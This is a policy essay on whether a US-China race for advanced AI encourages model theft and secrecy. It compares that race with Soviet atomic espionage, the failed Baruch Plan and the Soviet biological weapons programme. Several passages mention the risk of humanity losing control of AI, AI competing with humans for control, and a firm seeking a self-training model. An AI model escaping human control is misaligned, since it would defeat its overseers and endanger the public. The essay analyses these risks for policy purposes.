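# Whether a race between states to build advanced AI makes theft and secrecy more likely

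## What the argument claims and whether there is a race

A race to build advanced AI is a competition in which each side expects a large advantage from being first and speeds up because of the other. Most writers on the subject mean a race between the United States, whose companies lead, and China, whose companies trail by some months. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays on AI were reportedly read in Washington, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead, partly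 because a country well ahead could slow down for safety work without falling behind. Safety work here means work that lowers the chance of harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

Opponents of racing reply that trying to win would itself do damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race attractive, above all the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The fullest recent version of this reply is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues that the United States could lose the race or provoke a war, or that humanity could lose control of the AI. On the third risk, the paper argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a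 race would leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and discourage the two countries from cooperating on it. A race would also promote secrecy, which would make it harder to debate the risks openly.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the three authors, explains that developers in a race hide their research ideas so that competitors cannot copy them, and that a competitor who falls behind may catch up by stealing the leader's model.

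### Four claims

The argument runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Racing raises what the follower gains from theft.
2. Racing raises what the leader gains from secrecy.
3. Racing lowers spending on safety, and on security against theft.
4. Theft and secrecy in turn make the race worse.

The claim is that a race makes theft more likely than it would otherwise be, and a list of thefts does not establish that. Spies and employees stole industrial technology long before anyone spoke of an AI race, and a stolen model is worth money to a thief with no interest in superintelligence. Better evidence would be a change over time, such as intelligence services giving AI companies higher priority as the rivalry intensifies, or more thieves acting on a state's orders and targeting the most advanced systems. An engineer who copies files to found his own start-up is weak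 support at best. If a follower lawfully gets what it needs from published papers or open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), that counts against the claim.

Secrecy is hard to attribute to a race between states because leaders have many other motives for it. American companies keep secrets from one another, and they withhold some details because criminals could use them. The claim would be supported if a company stopped publishing and named a foreign rival as the reason, or if a government classified research, but not if the secrecy began with commercial competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to secrecy because public deliberation and accountability need transparency. That objection is much stronger when a leader hides a safety test than when it hides a training method.

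Racing could reduce safety by leaving researchers less time and by making officials afraid of falling behind. If racing doubled the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, researchers would have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before the next level arrived. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggested that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may get help from them, so speed harms safety less than it seems to. Formal models of the race mostly assume a trade-off between speed and safety. Shortened tests and broken safety commitments would be evidence that racing reduces safety, particularly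 where a developer gives a rival's progress as the reason. A developer holding back a finished model with a competitor close behind would be evidence against that claim.

A race's effect on security spending is less clear. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on both safety and security (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). The claim about secrecy implies the opposite, because a leader with valuable secrets has more reason to guard them. Both can be true if a company has to spend money and work more slowly to improve security, while its country suffers much of the loss from a theft. Whether companies behave this way has to be checked against their record.

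Theft and secrecy affect the race in turn. A theft narrows the lead, which reduces the extra time that Aschenbrenner hoped to use for safety. Secrecy makes each side unsure of the other's progress. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments can reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection as Brundage, agrees about this uncertainty but disagrees about speed. She sees the danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable.

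Theft might also weaken a race. If a rival can always steal its way back into contention, a lead does not last and is less worth running risks for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to argue against racing. The relevant historical evidence is what leaders did after they discovered a theft, and what followers did when they suspected a hidden programme. If they sped up, that would support the claim that theft and secrecy intensify a race, while a leader easing off would undermine it.

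### What a thief can take, and what the thief still needs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training, so they are the most complete prize for a thief. The thief still needs chips to run the model, a great many of them to serve a whole economy, and staff who can operate and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that catching up by theft depends on such skill, but add that AI systems may come to supply some of it.

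Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. An engineer can leave with some of them in his head. They can also help build the next model, whereas stolen weights become outdated as the leader builds better models. But using these methods requires training a model, which takes far more computing power than running a finished one. Chip designs are useful only to a country with factories that can make the chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced chips.

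Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer can collect these outputs through the ordinary paid service, with or without the owner's permission, so it does not need to break in. The developer must have its own model to train, and the result is an imitation of the original.

RAND has a five-level scale for how capable an attacker an AI company can keep from stealing its model weights. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three, judged that a quick fix was very unlikely to raise them to four or five, and concluded that companies could not prevent theft by a state at the time. If so, a determined state that has not yet benefited from a stolen model may have lacked the chips or the staff, or may have had an easier way to get what it wanted.

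### The objection that there is no race

All four claims assume a race between states, but some scholars deny that one exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a hazard separate from the hazards of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners. They granted that the talk reflected real shifts, including China's announcement that it sought global leadership in AI.

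Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He called the story of a US–China race for global dominance in large part a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In his view, the actual race to AGI was between companies, most of them American. If he is right, the incentives for secrecy and haste still exist but come mainly from competition between companies, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would do less to reduce them than its advocates hope.

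He also observed that many of the people who promote the story profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the examples of Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the American military. Both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale's Alexandr Wang, who told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States threefold, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies also use the story to oppose regulation, which they present as a handicap in the race. None of this shows that the story is false, since a contractor can profit from a real threat.

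More direct evidence on whether there is a race comes from what states do. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to low government investment in the most advanced systems, to researchers who still moved between companies and countries, and to the many open-weight models. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues noted that secrecy and technology controls remained below the level of the nuclear arms race, and that the US government had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. But treating openness as proof that no race is under way assumes that races produce secrecy, which is one of the claims that needs testing. A fair test has to identify a race by other signs, namely what each side expects to gain and whether it speeds up because of the other.

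By those criteria, it is doubtful that the Chinese government is competing to build superintelligence. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified at a House committee hearing on Chinese theft of American AI that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and do not have AGI as their goal (Chan, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to constraints on Chinese industry as well as Beijing's priorities. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in September that Chinese officials care most about widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Xi Jinping's language in January 2026 fits this picture fairly well. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), he called AI an epoch-making transformation and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach, but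 also warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told them to build AI into existing sectors.

Other evidence from 2026 points towards a race. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that a top Chinese official had described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that the people who build and regulate China's leading models did not intend to slow down while America improved its own. China's AI companies are more ambitious than its ministries. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu is spending the proceeds of its stock-market listing on the same goal. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. A LessWrong writer, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression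 in November that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

The Chinese government has at least considered what might come after AGI. Since 2024, its cyberspace regulator has listed AI that competes with humans for control as a future risk, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. These warnings show that the government takes superintelligence seriously, but not that it wants to build it.

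There is good evidence of a rivalry in which China is hurrying to catch up, but little public evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme would leave few traces. The claim about theft holds either way, because a follower that only wants capable AI in its factories and ministries still gains from copying the leader's model. Officials seem less likely to risk human survival if all they want is a lead in factory software.

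### The reply that states act on what they believe

A state can behave as if it is in a race even when it is not. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. He is writing about preventive attacks, but the same reasoning applies to espionage. A government that thinks its rival is close to a decisive lead has reason to steal, even if the rival is nowhere near one. Belief in a race can also start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

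IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as an open question whether Chinese leaders think an American superintelligence would leave China powerless, and notes that the answer depends on the size of the gap between the two countries' systems. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good, being a week behind does little harm. A follower with no hope of winning therefore still has a motive for theft, since copying the leader would be a way to keep the gap small. In a sign of alarm, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

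Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain the role of belief. Two states each choose whether to race, and the outcomes are numbered only to rank them from bad to good.

| Outcome | Payoffs as advocates of racing see them | Payoffs after the authors' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
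| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the advocates' version, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), although both would prefer that neither raced. The revisions lower the payoff of a mutual race because it risks catastrophe, and the payoff of racing alone because a lead may not bring domination. Racing then gains a state nothing if its rival holds back. The paper's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant choice is strictly correct, but racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races (1 against 0). With these payoffs, a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

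Their case therefore also requires that cooperation brings gains of its own and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Advocates of racing commonly deny the second point, saying that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* identifies this claim as the usual reason for dismissing diplomacy. If it is true, American restraint would achieve nothing, but if it is false, acting on it could lead China to race when it otherwise would not have.

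## The atomic bomb: secrecy, Soviet espionage and the failed plan for international control

Writers on an AI race most often compare it to the race for the atomic bomb. Americans who want a state programme for AGI take the Manhattan Project as their model, while Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats it as a warning. He likened America's present lead in AI to the four years after August 1945, when only America had the bomb, and suggested that China may be thinking of striking first. Historians can test the comparison against both sides' records, because much of the Soviet archive opened in the 1990s.

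### A race that Germany had left

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons, the splitting might spread through the uranium in a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would be the first to build a bomb using this reaction. In August 1939 he wrote a letter warning President Roosevelt of this, and Albert Einstein signed it.

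Germany did have a project, but it was small. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* and cites an estimate that the whole German effort involved about 1,000 people. Heisenberg later said the Nazi government was interested in nuclear physics because it worried about an American bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

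From 1942, the Americans were racing against Germany, which was barely competing. They found this out in November 1944, when a mission travelling behind the Allied armies seized German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The project continued even though the belief that had started the race had proved wrong. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it to deter Hitler, left at the end of 1944, but almost nobody followed him. The Americans still had a war with Japan to win, and some people already had another rival in mind. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians.

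### Physicists stop publishing

Secrecy about fission began with the scientists themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's attempt in early 1939 to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on chain reactions. His colleagues at Columbia University reluctantly held back their papers, and leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. His group also risked losing money for research on nuclear power if others published first. On 22 April 1939 it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Competition worked against secrecy at this stage because scientists won credit and funding by publishing.

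After the war began, some physicists started keeping their results secret. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result, but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

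That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Within weeks Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided which to withhold. The government took no part. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details of plutonium's discovery did not appear until after the war. This episode is the best evidence in the history of the bomb that a race makes the leader more secretive. People who disliked secrecy adopted it because they feared one particular rival, and the secrecy probably did that rival some harm.

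The Army took over in 1942 and made the secrecy official. Groves compartmented the work so that people knew only what their jobs required, and most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, says that much of this secrecy was primarily meant to keep the effort from the Germans. There were also domestic motives. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the project's leaders prioritized avoiding political oversight over preventing espionage.

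The same study points out that the project's leaders could not be choosy about talent in the middle of a world war. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis because of his work for the Communist Party, came to America with the British delegation and in 1944 joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had relaxed compartmentation there so that scientists could work on problems together. Haste weakened security even though the project's leaders were obsessed with secrecy, and Brundage fears it will do the same in AI.

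### What Moscow knew and when it acted

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics. The silence hid the details of the work, but it led him to conclude that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to start the British project, recounted this in a review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books.

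Flyorov's letter probably made little difference. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Moscow already had better evidence. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in the British civil service, passed on the committee's report that autumn, but Soviet officials did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap.

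Stalin ordered a feasibility study in September 1942, but the project stayed small. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, record that its central laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. In September 1944 the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, who had just worked through some 3,000 pages of new material on foreign research, complained to Beria that the Soviet effort was still completely unsatisfactory, particularly in its supply of raw materials. Stalin did not turn it into a crash programme until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

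By then Soviet spies had supplied a design. A bomb has to bring together a critical mass, enough material to sustain a chain reaction, before the heat blows it apart. With uranium, firing one piece into another, as in a gun, is fast enough. Plutonium nuclei split spontaneously so often that the reaction would start before the pieces met, so the Los Alamos scientists surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that compressed it from all sides, a method called implosion. Fuchs told the Soviets about the problem and the solution when they had no plutonium of their own to measure, and in June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the bomb.

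Theodore Hall also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, including methods of separating the type of uranium that bombs need. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the Soviets received the implosion design from two spies. Having two accounts was important because the Soviets feared disinformation and could check one against the other. Manhattan Project spies supplied about 10,000 pages in all. Historians are still discovering more of these spies. In 2019, The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* reported on Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

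Most of these people acted far more out of ideology than for money. Hall, who approached the Soviets himself, argued that they should follow the work on the bomb so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. He was thinking about the balance of power after the war, so the prospect of an American monopoly did encourage theft, although in his case it motivated a volunteer rather than a government.

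### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, essentially a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most probable date was mid-1953. The National Security Archive's *Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2019) calls the Soviet project a major challenge to American intelligence.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from about one year to about three. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports Holloway's view that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate about a year,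 but they work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and have some reason to give its scientists more credit than the spies.

These are guesses about a history that did not happen, but there are good reasons to keep them low. Soviet physicists were strong before the theft began. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a paper that Peierls had published openly to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. When Fuchs's description arrived, Khariton's team had to check everything in it because nobody could be sure it was reliable. The Soviets also had to build their own reactors and plutonium plant. Kurchatov first scheduled the bomb for 1947 and, even with the American design, finished two years late.

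Uranium was the Soviet programme's greatest worry. Medvedev (2015) points out in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that nobody had mined it in the Soviet Union before 1942, and in August 1945 the government did not know where it would find enough. Groves had set out to buy up the world's supply, and that December he claimed to control about 90 percent of it. The Soviets then found large deposits in their zone of Germany. According to official figures for 1951 cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, roughly half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is about as much time as all the spying saved, on the lowest estimate.

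The shortage of material made the stolen design more valuable. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so they could not have tested the simpler gun-type bomb in 1949. Their poor ore was good enough to make plutonium, and the spies had told them how to use the plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the West undermined its own attempt to control uranium by losing control of information.

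Some of the help was lawful. Within days of Hiroshima the Americans published the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had made the bomb. They thought the Soviets would learn most of it anyway, and they wanted to make clear what their own people could and could not discuss. Soviet engineers used the report as a primer and a list of problems to solve. Theft helped the Soviets very little with the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Fuchs's report on it was misleading, and the Soviets reached their own design in 1953.

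### Fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the fusion might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe checked the figures and found the fear unjustified. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and the calculations showed that the gas would lose energy faster. Teller and two colleagues explained this in a report that Los Alamos issued in August 1946, a year after the first test.

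Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use the episode to illustrate a trade-off between safety and speed. They write that Teller privately urged the government to delay, and that uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason development went ahead. They give no source for Teller's request, and the episode is weaker evidence than it seems. A few physicists spent some time checking the ignition risk with pencil and paper, which did not hold up the project. Some unease remained on the morning of the test in July 1945, when Fermi offered to take bets on whether the air would ignite. But Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why nobody waited for a fuller report. By then the deadline that mattered was the Potsdam conference, because Truman wanted to know whether the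 bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin.

Uncertainty about Germany had more influence on the decision to build a bomb at all. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Secrecy and haste also harmed people who worked on the bomb projects or lived near them. The Army did not warn people living around the test site in New Mexico, and afterwards told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. In the Soviet Union, prisoners mined uranium and constructed the building for the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk. In the plant's first years, its workers received very large doses of radiation, and its managers released radioactive waste into the river Techa. The Soviet Union was then behind and in a great hurry, which fits the claim that racing lowers spending on safety. But Stalin's government was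 also careless with workers' lives in many industries where it was not in a race.

### Bohr's proposal and the Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped to the Allies in 1943, thought that keeping the bomb secret from Moscow would bring on an arms race, because Soviet physicists were capable of building their own bomb. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without explaining how to make it, and to propose joint control while the three countries were still allies. Control would require each country to open its laboratories and industry to the others, and Bohr hoped the shared danger would make them willing to do so. He put this to both leaders in 1944. That September they rejected it and called for enquiries to make sure that he was not leaking information to the Russians.

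Stalin already knew about the project, so his allies' silence kept little from him and gave him grounds to think that they wanted the bomb for themselves. In 1945 the committee that advised Truman on the bomb recommended telling Stalin about it, but at Potsdam Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force.

Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, and might have taken the news as a threat. He still believes that Truman could have left less bitterness by speaking more plainly. In the ten months between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them, except to arrange talks at the United Nations.

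The American proposal for those talks grew out of a March 1946 report by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants could supply power stations or bombs and inspectors would be policing rival governments with strong motives to cheat. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving harmless research to individual countries. No country could then lawfully run its own enrichment plant, so discovering one would give the others clear warning and time to respond.

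Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying the stocks first, settling the controls afterwards, and leaving the veto alone. In December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

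According to Peierls's review, Stalin would have refused the plan even if it had kept the veto, because he suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent. The loss of the veto, which is the usual explanation for the failure, was also clearly unacceptable to Moscow. Stalin had some reason for his suspicion, since the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after scrapping them. Washington feared that it would disarm and then discover that Stalin had carried on in secret. Neither government could check on the other well enough to risk going first, which is still the main difficulty for schemes to inspect AI development.

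Espionage probably made agreement less likely. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, thanks to Fuchs, Stalin knew how few bombs the Americans had (nine in 1946), so the monopoly put less pressure on him to accept terms. American secrecy, meanwhile, led Britain to build its own bomb. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that denied atomic information even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb.

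### How far the analogy supports the argument about AI

The record only partly supports the claim that racing makes theft more likely. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes an all-out Soviet effort to obtain British and American military secrets while the three countries were allies. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post comparing the bomb with AI, points out that the Americans were also openly giving the Soviet Union a great deal through Lend-Lease, their wartime aid programme. Stalin's spies were therefore stealing atomic secrets before there was an open race, and before the Soviet Union had resumed its own research. The change in August 1945 was in how much effort Moscow put into using the secrets. Holloway found no evidence of leaks about the hydrogen bomb later, when the race was most intense, although by then defectors and decrypted cables had exposed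 much of the Soviet network.

There is better evidence that theft made the race worse, because American leaders responded to its discovery by speeding up. In January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a written confession, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its work on the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how far the case affected that decision, but says it definitely influenced his second directive on the bomb. The Soviet test was probably the larger cause, and espionage had brought the test forward.

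Stolen AI model weights are ready to run if the thief has the chips, which are the nearest equivalent to uranium. The Soviets, by contrast, still had four years of industrial work ahead of them after stealing the design for a plutonium bomb, because they had to produce the plutonium. Their case suggests that a follower short of chips would gain most from stealing methods that work with fewer or worse chips. However, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if progress comes mainly from making models larger, AI may have no single secret as valuable as implosion. A good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying is also very hard to steal.

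The Manhattan Project worked only for the US government and had nothing to sell, whereas the leading American AI developers are private companies that make money by letting the public use their models. Anyone can see roughly what those models do, so a follower does not have to infer that the technology exists from a gap in the journals. It can also imitate the models by distillation, which means training its own model on their outputs. A company that hid its best model completely would lose the income from it, which Groves never had to consider.

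Commercial use would also make the Acheson–Lilienthal plan much harder to apply to AI. Its international authority would have to own chips and data centres that banks, hospitals and shops use, whereas in 1946 hardly anyone outside the weapons programmes had a use for enriched uranium.

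## Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 ban: a treaty without inspection

The plan for international control of atomic energy failed largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could check on the other. A quarter of a century later, the two governments agreed to ban biological weapons, which use living agents such as bacteria and viruses to cause disease, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. President Nixon had announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its biological weapons programme. One stated reason was that the weapons were not militarily useful, so he was giving up little that his generals valued. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

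Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States. Together they deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

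At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the ban, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The new work used genetic engineering, for example to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Reserve plants could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

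### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

The Soviet records of the decision are still secret. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or later gave interviews, and none of them was cleared to know why the leadership acted. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, pieces together an explanation from their accounts and from studies of how the Soviet military chose its weapons.

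The KGB, the Soviet security service, had told all the scientists in briefings that America was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda. Zilinskas suspects many military planners believed it, because military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. He assumes the most senior intelligence officers saw the raw reports and knew the Americans had stopped.

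Letting the Soviets visit a former American weapons site did little to reassure them. The Soviet health minister toured the site, which was becoming a cancer laboratory, in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Anyone who distrusted Nixon could also claim that the weapons work had moved to universities and drug companies, and a tour of an army base could not disprove that.

American agencies had encouraged this distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

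It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception. Those papers date from 1986 onwards, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about 1971. Both judgements could be right, since a false report might persuade officials to make more anthrax within a programme they would have run anyway.

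### Biologists in need of money

The Soviet programme had struggled even when it had an American one to compete with. In August 1967, when the American programme still existed, a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match it. Yet by the end of the decade the work was going so badly that the military considered closing the programme. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

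Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the person who won over the leadership. His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and had to defend it against other officers. The two men could argue that the Pentagon was bound to turn genetic engineering into weapons. Brezhnev left military questions to the General Staff, which routinely copied new American technology. The General Staff also saw a use for biological weapons in a war with China.

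The programme's advocates therefore seem to have acted out of institutional interest, and they succeeded because of rivalry between states. Ovchinnikov could not have raised the money by warning about a country nobody feared. But this is an inference about a decision made in secret, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas themselves consider the motive unresolved. The Soviet Union had begun making biological weapons in 1928, when no other country had a programme.

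The Soviets had little need to steal American secrets because they learned a great deal lawfully from the United States, which had led the field before dropping out. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. Much of the American work was in print, including in two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime American effort, and in careless Pentagon reports on munitions. One Soviet bomblet closely resembles an American design that the Pentagon had declassified.

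### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On Monday 2 April 1979, a military laboratory called Compound 19 released anthrax spores into the air over Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He worked on the civilian side of the programme, not in the military laboratory, so his account is probably second-hand. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the main scientific investigation, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the leak to illustrate their formal model of races, but they misdate it to April 1982 and put the deaths at more than 100.

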